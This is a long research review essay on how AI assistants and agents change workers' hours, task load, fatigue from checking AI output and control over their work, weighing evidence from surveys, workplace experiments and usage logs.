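Neither trial shows what people did with the time they saved. Workers with a Copilot licence had 1.4 more hours a week in blocks of at least half an hour without email, and regular users had an estimated 4 more, but this shows only that they were not using email then. According to the companion report, they also created somewhat more Word documents and read their colleagues' documents more often.

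The largest direct evidence comes from Denmark. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. The workers came from 11 occupations in which chatbots should be especially useful, including accountants, office clerks, software developers and teachers. Among those who used chatbots, 85 percent said they put the time they saved into other tasks. About 30 percent spent more time on the same task, and fewer than 10 percent took more breaks or leisure. (People could give more than one answer.)

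These answers seem to contradict the Korean survey, in which workers took the saved time as slack. Both findings may be right, since a person can move on to the next task but do it more slowly. People may also be reluctant to say in a survey that they use AI to take longer breaks.

In any case, workers had saved little time to reallocate. An earlier version of the Danish study, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), put the average saving at 3 percent, or a little over an hour in a 40-hour week. But where employers encouraged chatbots, supplied their own and trained people to use them, 19 percent of workers reported saving more than an hour a day. All these figures are workers' own estimates, and a trial with software developers by the research organisation METR showed that such estimates can be badly wrong.

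AI also created work. Where employers did nothing to promote chatbots, 12 percent of users said the tools had given them extra work. Some of it was more of their existing tasks, but more often the tasks were new. About 42 percent of the new tasks involved producing content, such as drafts and ideas. Another 35 percent involved checking the quality of AI output or compliance with rules. The remaining quarter or so involved fitting AI into the workplace, for example by writing a policy on its use. The work of fitting AI in may shrink once the tools are established, but checking will probably last as long as people use them.

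Some of the extra work fell on people who had never used a chatbot. Four percent of all non-users and 10 percent of non-users who were teachers reported extra work. For the teachers, this was mostly watching for and responding to their students' use of AI. A comparison between users and non-users treats these people as unaffected, so it misses work that one person's AI use creates for another.

The 2024 European Working Conditions Survey asked a similar question about technology in general, in more than 36,600 face-to-face interviews across 35 countries. According to *Four decades of data reveal a European workforce transformed beyond recognition* (2026) by Eurofound, the EU agency that runs the survey, 30 percent of workers said technology had removed tasks from their job, and over 40 percent said it had added some. Eurofound takes this as a sign that work is intensifying.

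The figures do not fully support that reading. A worker who loses one task that took all morning and gains two that take ten minutes each has more tasks but less work. The figures are also mostly about other technology. The question covered Eurofound's category of "AI and other digital technologies", and only 12 percent of workers used generative AI in their jobs, according to *Europe's workers value safety, trust and well-being*, a summary of the first results. Even if all those users had gained tasks because of AI, they would make up less than a third of the people who reported added tasks. The survey does show that technology often adds tasks as well as removing them, and the Danish answers suggest that the same is true of chatbots.

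### Working hours

Humlum and Vestergaard also linked their survey to official monthly records of pay and hours. They compared chatbot users with non-users in the same occupation, before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Two years after the release, they found no sign that users' recorded hours had changed relative to non-users', and they could rule out an average difference of more than 2 percent. The same was true of earnings, even among people who used chatbots every day.

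In a 40-hour week, an effect of 2 percent would be 48 minutes, while the average reported saving of 3 percent is 72 minutes. So users did not cut their recorded hours by all the time they saved, though they may have cut them by part of it. The records are also less informative about unpaid work, since someone on a fixed salary who answers messages at night may not report the time. The Copilot trial measured some work outside normal hours. Workers with a licence spent 18 minutes less per week on email during that time, but the trial did not measure their total hours.

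Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025) reached a very different conclusion in *AI and the Extended Workday*. They used the American Time Use Survey, in which people describe the previous day in 15-minute steps. They ranked occupations by how much ChatGPT could help with their tasks and compared diaries from 2022 and 2023, leaving out the technology sector. Working time rose by 3.75 hours a week more in an occupation three-quarters of the way up the ranking than in one a quarter of the way up, and leisure fell by about the same amount.

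Diaries have an advantage over official records because they include unpaid work at home. The increase in working hours was also larger in states where people had searched Google more for ChatGPT, as one would expect if AI caused it. It appeared only in occupations whose normal week was under 45 hours, so AI did not seem to lengthen the longest weeks.

But 3.75 hours is too large to attribute to AI assistants alone. The study did not record who used AI, and few people did in 2023. Dillon and colleagues cite a national survey in which 24 percent of American workers had used generative AI at work by August 2024. Even if use in 2023 was as much as 30 percentage points higher in the more exposed occupations than in the less exposed ones, users would have had to work 12.5 more hours per week to account for all the extra hours. Employers could also have raised expectations for non-users, but hardly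 by enough in a single year to account for the rest.

Something else probably changed for the exposed occupations, many of which are office jobs. Jiang and colleagues allowed for changes that affected a whole industry or state in a given year, but not for changes specific to an occupation. Different people also filled in the diaries each year.

The same paper has a longer analysis covering 2004 to 2023, in which occupations more exposed to AI patents had longer working hours. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of exposure was associated with 2.25 more hours per week, or about half as much when the team compared each occupation only with itself over time. The analysis covers AI in general, from speech recognition to software that monitors workers, so it provides little evidence about assistants in particular.

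The Danish result could instead be too low. If AI raised the workload of everyone in an occupation, users and non-users would both work longer, and comparing them would not reveal the increase. Humlum and Vestergaard checked for this and found that the 11 exposed occupations made up about 20 percent of all hours worked in Denmark both before and after chatbots arrived. That makes a rise on the American scale very unlikely in Denmark, at least in recorded hours. The Danish study is the better guide to the effect of chatbots because it identifies the people who used them.

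### Pace and breaks at one company

Even if people work the same hours, they can fit more work into each one. None of these datasets measures this intensity well. Xingqi Maggie Ye and Aruna Ranganathan came closest to measuring it, by watching people work. In 2025 they spent eight months studying the 200-person American technology company whose employees took on extra work with AI. Ye was regularly on site, attended meetings and conducted more than 40 interviews. She told Counts that she and Ranganathan had no fixed hypothesis about whether AI would reduce work.

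Ye described three changes. People took on tasks that someone else would previously have done, or that nobody would have tried. They worked during what used to be breaks, sending a prompt at lunch, just before a meeting, or in the evening when an idea came to them. They also did more things at once, running AI in the background while they reviewed code or sat in a meeting. Some ran several AI agents at the same time.

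In terms of the equation, the number of tasks rose and slack fell. Hours may also have grown, because work spread into more of the day, but the researchers did not report a measurement of total hours worked. Sending a prompt at lunch can end the break even though it adds almost nothing to the hours on a timesheet.

While prompting and experimenting, people spoke of momentum and of being able to do more, but when they looked back over their work as a whole, some said they felt busier, more stretched or less able to switch off. A survey given straight after a task could therefore get more positive answers about AI than one covering the past month.

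Observing a single firm can show how extra work arises. Microsoft's logs could record that someone sent a message at 9 pm, but not that the sender had taken on a colleague's task because AI made it look easy. The single-firm study also shows that free access to AI does not always reduce people's workload.

The study had no comparison group, however, so it cannot show how much of the change AI caused. Technology companies had other reasons to speed up in 2025, including competition, investors' expectations and employees' fears for their jobs. The interviews also relied on people's memory of how they had worked before. Because the study covered only one company, it cannot show how common the pattern is. Support workers at Taobao, for example, cannot start new projects whenever they like, as engineers at a small technology firm can.

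### Why the findings seem to conflict

Most of the disagreement disappears once the quantities are separate:

| Evidence | Time per task | Number or range of tasks | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot trial (Dillon and colleagues) | Lower for email | No clear change | Less email out of hours, no data on the total |
| Alibaba experiment (Ni and colleagues) | Slightly lower | No clear change | No data |
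| Danish surveys and records (Humlum and Vestergaard) | Lower, by users' own account | Higher for some | No change above 2 percent |
| American diaries (Jiang and colleagues) | No data | No data | Higher in exposed occupations |
| Technology company (Counts) | No data | Higher | Spread over more of the day |
| European survey (Eurofound) | No data | Tasks added more often than removed | No data |

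Only the Danish and American figures on hours directly contradict each other. The other findings are consistent with people doing particular tasks faster, filling much of the saved time with other work and stopping work at their usual time.

The two experiments may still understate how much work AI adds, because each compared people with and without an assistant under the same employer. If managers respond to AI by raising everyone's targets, both groups get busier and the difference between them stays the same. Rising norms of the kind behind the autonomy paradox have the same effect. Four weeks, or even six months with a handful of licences, is also a short time for targets or norms to change. At Taobao, the rule for assigning customers to workers stayed the same throughout the experiment.

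The age of the tools also matters. The Copilot trial covered the product's first year, and the Alibaba experiment tested short text suggestions in early 2024. Neither involved AI agents, which can work while the person does something else. An agent could save hours where these assistants saved minutes, but the person can fill that time by starting a second agent while the first is running. Some people at Ye's company were already doing this, but observing one firm cannot show whether they ended up with less work or more.

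### Chosen and imposed extra work

In the demand-control model, the same amount of extra work can affect two people differently, depending on whether they also gain control. A designer who uses AI to try some programming has higher demands but also more control, so the job becomes more active. A teacher who has to check homework for AI writing has higher demands without gaining control.

The Danish survey includes both kinds of extra work. New tasks were more common where employers trained people to use AI, and Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that employers may offer this training to help workers handle new responsibilities. Some of those workers may have wanted the responsibilities, but a count of new tasks does not show which ones. Non-users who gained work because of AI are a clearer case, since they had not chosen the tool that caused it.

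Jiang and colleagues looked at bargaining power instead. In their long-run data, exposure to AI was associated with a larger increase in hours where a few employers dominated local hiring and workers had little chance to go elsewhere, and in industries with strong competition for customers. They argue that workers in a weak bargaining position cannot turn higher productivity into time off. They also found that after the shift to remote work in 2020, hours rose more in occupations with greater exposure to AI monitoring. The doubts about the size of their estimates apply here too, but we would expect this pattern if much of the extra work was not the workers' choice.

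Taobao's workers controlled whether they used each suggestion but not which customers they got, which an algorithm decided. In an anonymous survey five months after the experiment, 67 percent of the 834 respondents said they tended to follow suggestions at peak hours or when their workload was high, and only 9 percent when it was light. They seem to have thought of the assistant as a way to cope with pressure. The logs only partly support this, because workers used suggestions slightly less often when they had more chats open.

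Extra work can also start as a choice and become an obligation once other people expect it. Ye's suggestions for employers are mostly ways to restore control over the pace of work. Teams could deal with non-urgent AI output in batches instead of as it arrives, keep some hours free of interruptions and set aside time to talk to each other. The study did not test these suggestions. They would at least require employers to accept that some output will wait, which an employer who has just raised targets because of AI is unlikely to do.

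## Does checking and supervising AI tire people?

AI assistants can make a single task less demanding, but people who check and correct a lot of AI output report more mental effort and fatigue. Almost all of this evidence is people's own ratings, and much of it comes from companies that sell AI software or advice on using it.

### Single suggestions and chats

One small study, *Developers' Experience with Generative AI* (Brandebusemeyer, Schimmer and Arnrich, 2025), found both effects in the same people. It followed 22 employees of the software company SAP in California, nearly all developers. In two sessions a few days apart, each person did twelve short tasks, such as writing code, finding a bug or summarising an email. Half worked without GitHub Copilot in the first session, and everyone had it in the second. After each task, they rated its mental workload on a standard questionnaire that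 also covers time pressure and frustration. Schimmer works for SAP, and an SAP research programme funded Brandebusemeyer's work.

Copilot suggests code inline as a developer types and also has a chat window. People's workload scores were roughly 45 percent lower than without Copilot when they used only the inline suggestions, and about a third lower when they used only the chat. When they used both on the same task, their scores did not differ reliably from those without Copilot. The results for time were similar.

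This does not show that a second way of using AI cancels the benefit of the first, because people chose how to use Copilot. The screen recordings suggest that they mostly switched when the first method was not working, so using both was a sign that a task was going badly, and the task might have felt just as hard without any help. The same problem makes the other results look better than they should, because a task that needs only a suggestion or two is probably an easy one. When the researchers compared whole groups and sessions, which mostly avoids the problem, they found no reliable difference in how long the tasks took.

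Between the sessions, the participants logged 445 tasks from their ordinary work, 120 of which involved AI. They felt more productive on the AI tasks but also rated them as more demanding. The published statistics imply that all 21 participants who used AI rated mental load higher, on average, for their AI tasks than for their other tasks.

The sessions and the log made different comparisons, which may explain why their results seem to contradict each other. The sessions compared similar tasks with and without Copilot. The log compared the tasks people used AI for with the tasks they did alone, which may have been easier to begin with. Suppose a difficult bug rates 6 out of 7 without AI and 5 with it, while a routine message rates 3. A developer who uses AI only for the bug will log a 5 for AI work and a 3 for other work, even though AI made the day easier.

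Brandebusemeyer and colleagues favor another explanation: everyday AI work involves more switching between coding, testing and different ways of using the AI. They cite an eye-tracking study in which developers had a higher mental load when they knew AI had written the code they were repairing. Real tasks also require more checking because they are harder than the session tasks, which took under six minutes on average without Copilot. The log does not show which of these explanations is right. The researchers had also encouraged everyone to use AI for at least an hour a day, so some people may have used it for tasks it did not suit.

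### From doing the work to overseeing it

AI seems to ease checking less than any other part of the work. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 knowledge workers who used generative AI at work at least once a week. They recruited the workers through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and 72 percent were under 35. Six of the seven authors were at Microsoft and the other was at Carnegie Mellon University.

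The participants described 936 real tasks. For each one, they rated how much effort six kinds of thinking took compared with working without AI, from "much less effort" to "much more effort".

| Kind of thinking | Less effort with AI | More effort with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Organising and summarising ideas | 79% | 5% |
| Putting ideas together | 76% | 5% |
| Recalling facts | 72% | 4% |
| Breaking down a problem | 72% | 4% |
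| Applying knowledge to a problem | 69% | 5% |
| Evaluating and checking quality | 55% | 16% |

In their written answers, people described spending less effort on finding information and more on verifying it. They also described spending more effort on fitting the AI's answer to their needs than on solving the problem. A nurse, for instance, had ChatGPT write a pamphlet for newly diagnosed diabetic patients and then checked it against her hospital's guidelines. Lee and colleagues call this a shift from carrying out a task to "stewardship" of it. Most people still found checking easier than before, but it probably makes up a larger share of their remaining effort.

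A low effort rating can also mean that someone has stopped looking closely. Participants said they had thought critically in 59 percent of the tasks, and they were less likely to have done so when they were more confident in the AI's ability to do the task. Those with more confidence in their own ability reported more critical thinking and found evaluation more effortful. Forty-four participants said they lacked the time to think critically, including a sales representative who had to meet a daily quota or risk losing the job. An employer that judged a tool by effort ratings alone could mistake careless checking for a lighter workload.

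### "AI brain fry"

In 2026, researchers ran several large surveys on the mental strain of overseeing AI. For *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”*, Bedard, Kropp and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,488 full-time workers at large American companies. They came from Boston Consulting Group (BCG), which advises companies on adopting AI, and the University of California, Riverside.

In the research reported in Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026), the main question was whether AI users had ever had mental fatigue from "excessive use of, interaction with, and/or oversight of AI tools" beyond their cognitive capacity. Fourteen percent said yes. Some described a buzzing feeling, mental fog or headaches, and a finance director had to stop work until the next day after a long exchange with an AI.

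The question is a poor measure of how serious the problem is, because someone who had one bad afternoon and someone who gets a headache every week would both answer yes. The wording also names AI as the cause, so a respondent who is tired for several reasons has to decide whether AI is to blame. Bedard and her co-author Gabriella Kellerman told Axios that brain fry is different from burnout, which is a chronic condition.

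Workers whose AI use required a lot of oversight reported 14 percent more mental effort, 12 percent more mental fatigue and 19 percent more information overload than those whose AI use required less (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘AI brain fry’ is real*). Reading and interpreting AI-written text counted as high oversight, while leaving an agent to complete administrative tasks did not. Axios reports that brain fry can be less common when AI replaces routine or repetitive work. These results suggest that fatigue depends more on how much output people have to read and judge than on how much of the work AI does.

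The number of tools may also matter. People who used up to three AI tools reported higher productivity, but those who used four or more reported much lower productivity. Bedard told Rogelberg that people got a lot more done but felt "like there were too many decisions to make".

### More enjoyment and more mental load

People can enjoy their work more even when it becomes more mentally demanding. BCG's *AI at Work* (2026) surveyed 11,749 employees in 14 countries and regions, and asked regular AI users how their enjoyment of work and cognitive load had changed since they adopted AI. Sixty-seven percent reported more enjoyment and satisfaction, and 41 percent reported more cognitive load. These shares add up to 108 percent, so at least 8 percent of these users must have reported both. About a third of the sample were senior leaders, far more than in a typical workforce, and leaders gave the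 most positive answers. Among employees without managerial duties, 57 percent reported more enjoyment and 37 percent reported more cognitive load.

BCG describes a "honeymoon" in which people at first enjoy the mental challenge. Among those who had used AI regularly for less than six months, people with a higher cognitive load were 43 percentage points more likely than others to enjoy work more. Among those who had used it for over a year, the gap was 21 points. These groups are different people, so the smaller gap doesn't prove that the enjoyment fades with time, though it may well. Anyone who found AI exhausting and gave it up would no longer count as a regular user, so the survey may miss the people AI tired most.

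The same survey suggests where the extra load comes from. Of all respondents, 52 percent agreed that AI had increased the time they spent reviewing and correcting its output, 67 percent that it had taken over simpler tasks and left them with complex, high-stakes work, and 47 percent that their role had shifted towards managing and directing AI. In its press release, BCG (2026) described this last result as nearly half of respondents spending more time directing AI than doing the work itself. That is a much stronger claim, because a role can shift towards directing AI without this taking up most of the day.

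### 6.4 hours a week

Hinds, Hoffman and colleagues (2026), in *The Work AI Index 2026*, estimated how much time people spend making AI usable, which they call "botsitting". They surveyed 6,000 full-time workers in the United States, Britain and Australia who do most of their work on a computer. Their sponsor, Glean, sells software that gives AI tools access to a company's internal information.

AI users reported spending an average of 6.4 hours a week on this work. That included 2.3 hours giving the AI information it lacked, 2.2 hours supervising its output and 1.7 hours fixing problems with it. They spent the rest cleaning up and moving between tools.

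The total is a rough estimate. It made up 37 percent of people's time with AI, which implies that they spent about 17 hours a week using AI tools, or more than two fifths of a 40-hour week. The sample leaned towards senior staff, technology companies and heavy users of AI. People also check and improve a draft at the same time, so it is hard for them to remember how long they spent on each.

Glean's *The hidden work of making AI usable* subtracts the 6.4 hours from the 11 hours a week that workers said AI saved them, and concludes that more than half of the saving "comes back in another form". That subtraction is valid only if workers ignored the time they spent checking when they estimated their savings. If they had already deducted it, Glean has counted it twice. Not all of this time is wasted, either. People who said AI had improved both their productivity and the quality of their work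 spent 40 percent of their AI time on botsitting, compared with 33 percent for those who reported the least benefit.

Fixing problems seems to tire people more than supplying information or supervising output. People were 40 percent more likely to feel worn out by AI for every additional 10 percent of their AI time that they spent fixing problems. The figure was 25 percent for supplying information, and supervising output had the weakest link to feeling worn out. If reading the output tires people less than repairing it, more reliable AI would help, at least until employers gave each person more of it to supervise.

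Hinds and colleagues also found that 50 percent of workers whose AI tools could not reach the information they needed felt worn out by AI, compared with 18 percent of other workers. Glean sells a remedy for this problem. The gap is large enough to take seriously, but people fed up with AI may also be quicker to say that it lacks information.

The surveys by Bedard, BCG and Hinds questioned each person only once, so they cannot show that overseeing AI caused the fatigue. People with too much work may use more AI, and so have more output to check, but be tired for other reasons. In the brain fry study, 34 percent of those with brain fry intended to leave their employer, compared with 25 percent of those without it. Brain fry may make people want to leave, but people who already dislike their jobs may also be more likely to say that AI exhausts them.

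### What supervising a coding agent involves

Usage records show how people supervise AI agents, but not how tiring they find it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. In each turn, the user gives an instruction and the agent works until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. Half of the turns lasted less than about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes by January 2026, up from under 25 minutes about three months earlier. Most supervision therefore consisted of quick exchanges, unlike the long watches of the control-room operators Bainbridge described.

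By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. New users let it run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while people who had used it about 750 times did so in more than 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. They seem to have stopped approving every step and started watching for problems instead.

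Users most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical information or correct it (32 percent of interruptions). Another 17 percent of interruptions came when the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. The agent also stopped by itself, most often to offer a choice between approaches (35 percent of stops). On complex tasks, it stopped to ask questions more often than users interrupted it. Someone supervising an agent therefore makes some real decisions about the work, but also has to wait, answer questions and notice mistakes.

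Supervising an agent may take as much effort with fewer approvals, because approving a small step may take only a glance, whereas spotting an error in a long run of work takes sustained attention. Experienced users may also have interrupted more because they took on harder projects. Anthropic used Claude to classify the reasons for stopping. The data cover one product used mostly for software, which people can test by running it. Contracts can't be tested this way, so a lawyer might have to read more to supervise an agent.

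The work increases with each extra agent. Suppose an agent works alone for a certain time between stops, and the person then needs some time to check the result and give the next instruction. The number of agents that will keep one person fully occupied is:

number of agents = 1 + (minutes the agent works alone ÷ minutes the person needs at each stop)

If an agent works for 10 minutes and then stops while a person spends 5 minutes checking its work, three agents fill all of the person's time, and with a fourth, agents have to wait. If a new version does the same work in 5 minutes, two agents fill the person's time. Faster agents therefore make supervision more intense unless their work also becomes quicker to check.

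The formula is optimistic because it leaves out the effort of remembering what each agent was doing. Axios reports that people who oversee several agents or use several tools are among those most at risk of brain fry. Rogelberg recounts a similar experience described by Francesco Bonacci, the founder of a software company, who found it so easy to start new work with AI that he ended up with many half-finished projects.

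### An active job or a high-strain one?

Supervising agents looks like an active job when people choose how many to run and when to deal with them, and like a high-strain job when these are set by a queue or a target. The theory of limited mental capacity predicts that both groups will tire as they make more decisions. The demand-control model predicts that the people without this choice will suffer more, even if both groups make the same number of decisions.

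Companies that sell agents tend to describe the active version. Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026) argues that as agents do more of the work, people have "more room to direct the work" and make decisions. That is true of a developer who starts a third agent out of curiosity and can close it if it becomes too much, but not of one whose deadlines assume that three agents are always running.

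Setting the pace also includes deciding what to check. Experienced Claude Code users let routine steps go through and stepped in when they thought it mattered. An employer who required them to approve every action would give them more decisions to make and less control over their work. Anthropic opposes such requirements, arguing that they create friction without necessarily making agents safer. The company has a commercial interest in agents that need fewer approvals, but the demand-control model gives an independent reason to avoid needless ones. When safety requires an approval, the employer can still give people enough time to review the action properly.

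Liability for errors makes a heavy workload worse if people cannot act on it. Someone who must meet a quota and also answer for an agent's mistakes is pushed to work quickly while needing to check carefully. The sales representative in Lee and colleagues' survey was under such pressure to be quick. A marketing writer in the same survey was not responsible for verifying the AI's text because another part of the team did that. Many companies have not settled who is responsible. In BCG's survey, 47 percent of respondents ranked accountability for AI among their top three concerns for the next few years, and half said their company had no clear guidance on managing teams of people and AI.

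The published results of these surveys do not relate fatigue to decision authority, so they cannot be used to test directly which theory is right. Seniority is a rough substitute, because senior people usually have more authority. In BCG's survey, 48 percent of leaders reported a higher cognitive load, compared with 37 percent of employees without managerial duties, but leaders were also more likely to report enjoying their work more. ITPro reports that in the separate brain fry study, about 9 percent of people in management and leadership had experienced brain fry, compared with 18 percent in software development and 26 percent in marketing.

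The demand-control model predicts that people with a lot of control can face higher demands without more fatigue. This could explain the pattern among leaders, but they are also better paid, often chose the AI strategy themselves, and may pass the tedious checking on to their staff.

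## Do workers gain or lose control?

People who use AI assistants often report more freedom in their work, but many of them chose the tools themselves, and people with more say at work are more likely to adopt them. Low decision authority is mainly associated with algorithmic management, where software schedules, instructs or monitors workers. When employers make AI use compulsory, people who otherwise control their own work also lose the choice of whether to use it.

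A worker can gain control over one decision and lose it over another. For example, a recruiter whose employer requires them to use AI may still set their own pace and reject any candidate the software recommends.

### Workers with more say use AI more

Eurofound's *European Working Conditions Survey 2024* has the best sample for studying control, a random selection of workers that includes the self-employed. Most of the interviews took place in the first half of 2024, before AI agents were common.

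*From Exposure to Adoption* uses two measures of control from this survey. Task discretion, which is close to decision authority, is whether people can choose the order, methods and speed of their work. Organisational influence is how far employees have a say beyond their own tasks, for example whether managers consult them before setting objectives and whether they can apply their own ideas. The survey asked whether people used "artificial intelligence that simplifies complex mental tasks or makes recommendations" and gave ChatGPT as one example, so the question mostly concerns assistants. The yes-or-no answers do not show how often people used AI or whether they had a choice.

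Among 28,007 employees, those with more organisational influence were more likely to turn an opportunity to use AI into actual use. An occupation is more exposed to AI if language models could speed up more of its tasks. For two people in the same occupation who differ by one standard deviation in influence, the gap between their chances of using AI is 1.6 percentage points wider if the occupation is one standard deviation more exposed. That is a noticeable difference, since only 12 percent of workers used AI. Task discretion had a similar effect when considered alone, but almost none after adjusting for education, the kind of task and organisational influence.

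A simple comparison of users with non-users would therefore credit AI with control that the users already had. Using AI may also make it easier for people to apply their own ideas, which would lead them to report more influence. The survey interviewed each person only once, so it cannot show whether the AI use or the control came first.

More encouragingly, Eurofound's press release *New technologies reshaping work, not destroying jobs* reports that users of generative AI had fewer monotonous tasks and were more likely to assess the quality of their own work, particularly if they were professionals or managers. But professionals and managers tend to have varied jobs anyway, so AI may not explain the difference. Assessing one's own work is also an ambiguous sign of control, because it can mean either that a supervisor trusts the worker's judgement or that the worker now has to check AI output.

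Eurofound also found that workers had become less able to influence collective work processes and apply their own ideas, although their use of skills and access to training had improved. Generative AI is unlikely to be the main cause, since few people used it and it had been widely available for less than two years. But the decline affects how employers introduce AI. Twenty-one percent of employees had neither formal representation nor meetings where they could express their views, so they had no regular way to object to a new tool.

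### Control is lowest where software gives the instructions

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger survey on both AI assistants and algorithmic management, interviewing 70,316 workers across the EU by telephone in late 2024 and early 2025 (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues, 2025, *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in Europe*). Thirty percent had used an AI tool for work at least once in the previous year, mostly a chatbot, and 20 percent used one every week. Most users said the tools made their tasks easier, but interviewers did not ask whether the tools gave them more control.

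The findings on algorithmic management come from separate questions. Software set the working time of 24 percent of workers, allocated tasks to 21 percent, gave instructions to 10 percent and set the pace for 5 percent. Eurofound's *A new world of work* reports lower figures from the other European survey. Ten percent of workers said a computer program determined when they had to work, at least to some extent, and 16 percent said one allocated their tasks. The surveys were less than a year apart, so most of the gap between the scheduling figures probably comes from the wording. Someone whose manager approves a computer-generated rota might say that software sets their hours but not that it determines them.

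People who used AI tools were no more likely than others to have software managing them. AI use had a correlation of 0.006 with having software direct one's work and 0.009 with having software evaluate it. Algorithmic management was most common among people whose only digital tool at work was a mobile device. The 24 percent figure is therefore not evidence about AI assistants. It is easy to misread because the European Commission's *Survey results show that one in three EU workers use AI tools* (2025) presents it alongside the figure for AI use. The same summary describes employers as using "AI and other tools" to monitor the hours of 37 percent of workers, but the survey question covered all digital monitoring, including ordinary entry cards.

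Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues grouped workers by the combination of monitoring and management software they faced. They measured autonomy as freedom to choose the order, methods and speed of work, and compared each group's autonomy with that of people who used digital tools but faced little or none of this software. They adjusted for country, sector, occupation, income and several other characteristics.

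| What the software does | Share of workers | Difference in autonomy (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors computer activity and evaluates work | 9% | −0.03, not statistically significant |
| Monitors location or physical activity and directs work | 7% | −0.11 |
| All of these | 2% | −0.30 |

Being monitored on a computer and scored by software was associated with little loss of autonomy. The loss was larger when software gave workers instructions and tracked their movements, as one would expect if authority depends on who chooses the next step. Even the largest difference was modest, and the software and the other characteristics together explained only about 3 percent of the variation in autonomy.

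It is also uncertain whether this software reduces autonomy, because employers may install it in jobs they already control tightly, such as delivery driving. People who used no digital tools also had 0.17 standard deviations less autonomy than the comparison group, so a job can limit workers' freedom without any software.

Workers keep more authority if they can challenge the software's decisions. In Eurofound's survey, 26 percent of workers said a program decided some elements of their work, and just over half of those workers knew of a clear procedure for raising a disagreement. National institutions may also matter. Germany has a large manufacturing sector but relatively few workers whom software both tracks and directs. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues suggest that German works councils, through which employees negotiate with management, have limited the use of such software.

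### When employers require AI

An office worker with no algorithmic manager can still lose the choice of whether to use AI. Some employers now track how much each person uses it, include that usage in performance reviews or set a minimum level of use. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on such a minimum, based on the full text of employees' queries at a Chinese medical-device company.

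In March 2025 the company gave its office, sales and research staff an assistant that could search internal documents and customer records. Only 14.8 percent tried it in the first month. The chief executive's office then ordered all of these roughly 5,000 employees to send at least 200 queries a month, or roughly nine per working day. Employees who missed the target got a warning the first time and faced a fine of about 2 percent of average monthly pay if they missed it again.

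The order led many employees to try the assistant. Another 31.2 percent used it for the first time in April and 9.1 percent in May. But about 45 percent of employees had still not used it two months after the order, despite the threat of a fine.

Many of those who complied sent queries just to meet the target. Twelve percent of users sent exactly 200 queries, and 95 percent sent no more than 220. Queries surged towards the end of each month, and 31 percent were exact repeats or unrelated to work. Employees had lost the right to decide whether AI was useful for a task, and they recovered part of it by sending queries they did not need. In the demand-control model, the target moved their jobs slightly towards high strain, because it added work and took away a choice.

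Headquarters halved the target in July after branches reported that 200 queries took too much time. It announced the change in a memo instead of a formal notice, and some branches waited for confirmation. Nineteen branches switched at once, others switched later, and 15 kept the old target until at least December. Gong and colleagues could therefore compare employees in branches that had switched with those in branches that had not.

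The lower target cut the average number of queries by 29 a month, or 30 percent. Repeated and off-task queries accounted for about 90 percent of the drop, while the number of original, work-related queries hardly changed. Among the 500 or so salespeople with individual records, monthly sales rose by 7 percent.

The switch convincingly explains the change in queries, which closely followed it in each branch. The increase in sales is harder to explain. Even if each abandoned query had taken five minutes, dropping 29 a month would have freed only about two and a half hours, or 1.5 percent of a 160-hour month. Salespeople may also have benefited from avoiding a month-end rush of pointless queries, or from using the assistant more thoughtfully. Branches that acted quickly on the memo may have been better managed in other ways, although sales had followed similar trends in both groups before the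 switch.

Gong and colleagues compared a demanding requirement with a milder one, so their results do not show what would have happened if the company had dropped the requirement. They also did not ask employees how much control they felt they had. The results show that a usage count can rise without any increase in useful work, and that an employer can relax a target without losing much of value. They also support one argument for requirements, since few people tried the assistant unprompted and some of those who tried it because of the order may have found a use for it.

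Workers can feel pressure to use AI even when no rule requires it. Surati, Bellini and Black (2026), in *Resume-ing Control*, interviewed 22 people in the United States who used generative AI to recruit staff. Many felt they had no real choice about using it. Some had instructions from senior managers, some needed AI to keep up their own productivity, and some were responding to applicants who used AI themselves. If AI lets each applicant apply for more jobs, a recruiter who reads every application unaided falls behind, even if the employer lets recruiters choose their own tools.

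### Whose judgement prevails

The recruiters in these interviews believed that they made the final decision. Surati and colleagues call AI an "invisible architect" and argue that it had often shaped the decision before the recruiters made it. It helped to write the job requirements, drew up the criteria for judging interviews and summarised what candidates had said. In the four-stage classification of automation by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, the recruiters still made the choice, but the software had gathered and analysed much of the information behind it.

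Recruiters who read only a summary cannot object to what it omits, so they could plausibly lose control without noticing. Surati and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI recommendations influenced people's choices between candidates, although the participants were not recruiters. But recruiters have long relied on job descriptions and interview notes that other people wrote. Interviews also cannot show that anyone would have hired a different person without AI. The sample was small and self-selected. The team contacted 560 people through LinkedIn and interviewed 19 of them, plus three it found by other means.

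Researchers can use logs to measure how often people follow AI suggestions when they are free to refuse. In the Alibaba experiment, Ni and colleagues found that 17.9 percent of the support workers with an assistant never used it and 6.2 percent used it in every chat, which suggests that workers did have a choice. Over the four weeks, workers followed suggestions in full increasingly often, while the rate of partial use stayed about the same. They may have learned that the suggestions were good, or they may have stopped thinking about them. The logs would look the same in either case, so they can't be used to tell whether workers were exercising their authority with thought.

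Hosanagar and Ahn (2026), in *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, tested what happens when people's role shrinks to approval. Participants wrote a 1,000-word creative piece under one of three arrangements. In one of them, AI came up with the ideas, outlined, drafted and edited, and the person mainly confirmed or rejected the result. This arrangement produced the lowest-quality writing and the least satisfied writers. It took about as long as the others, so taking decisions away from people did not save time, at least for this task.

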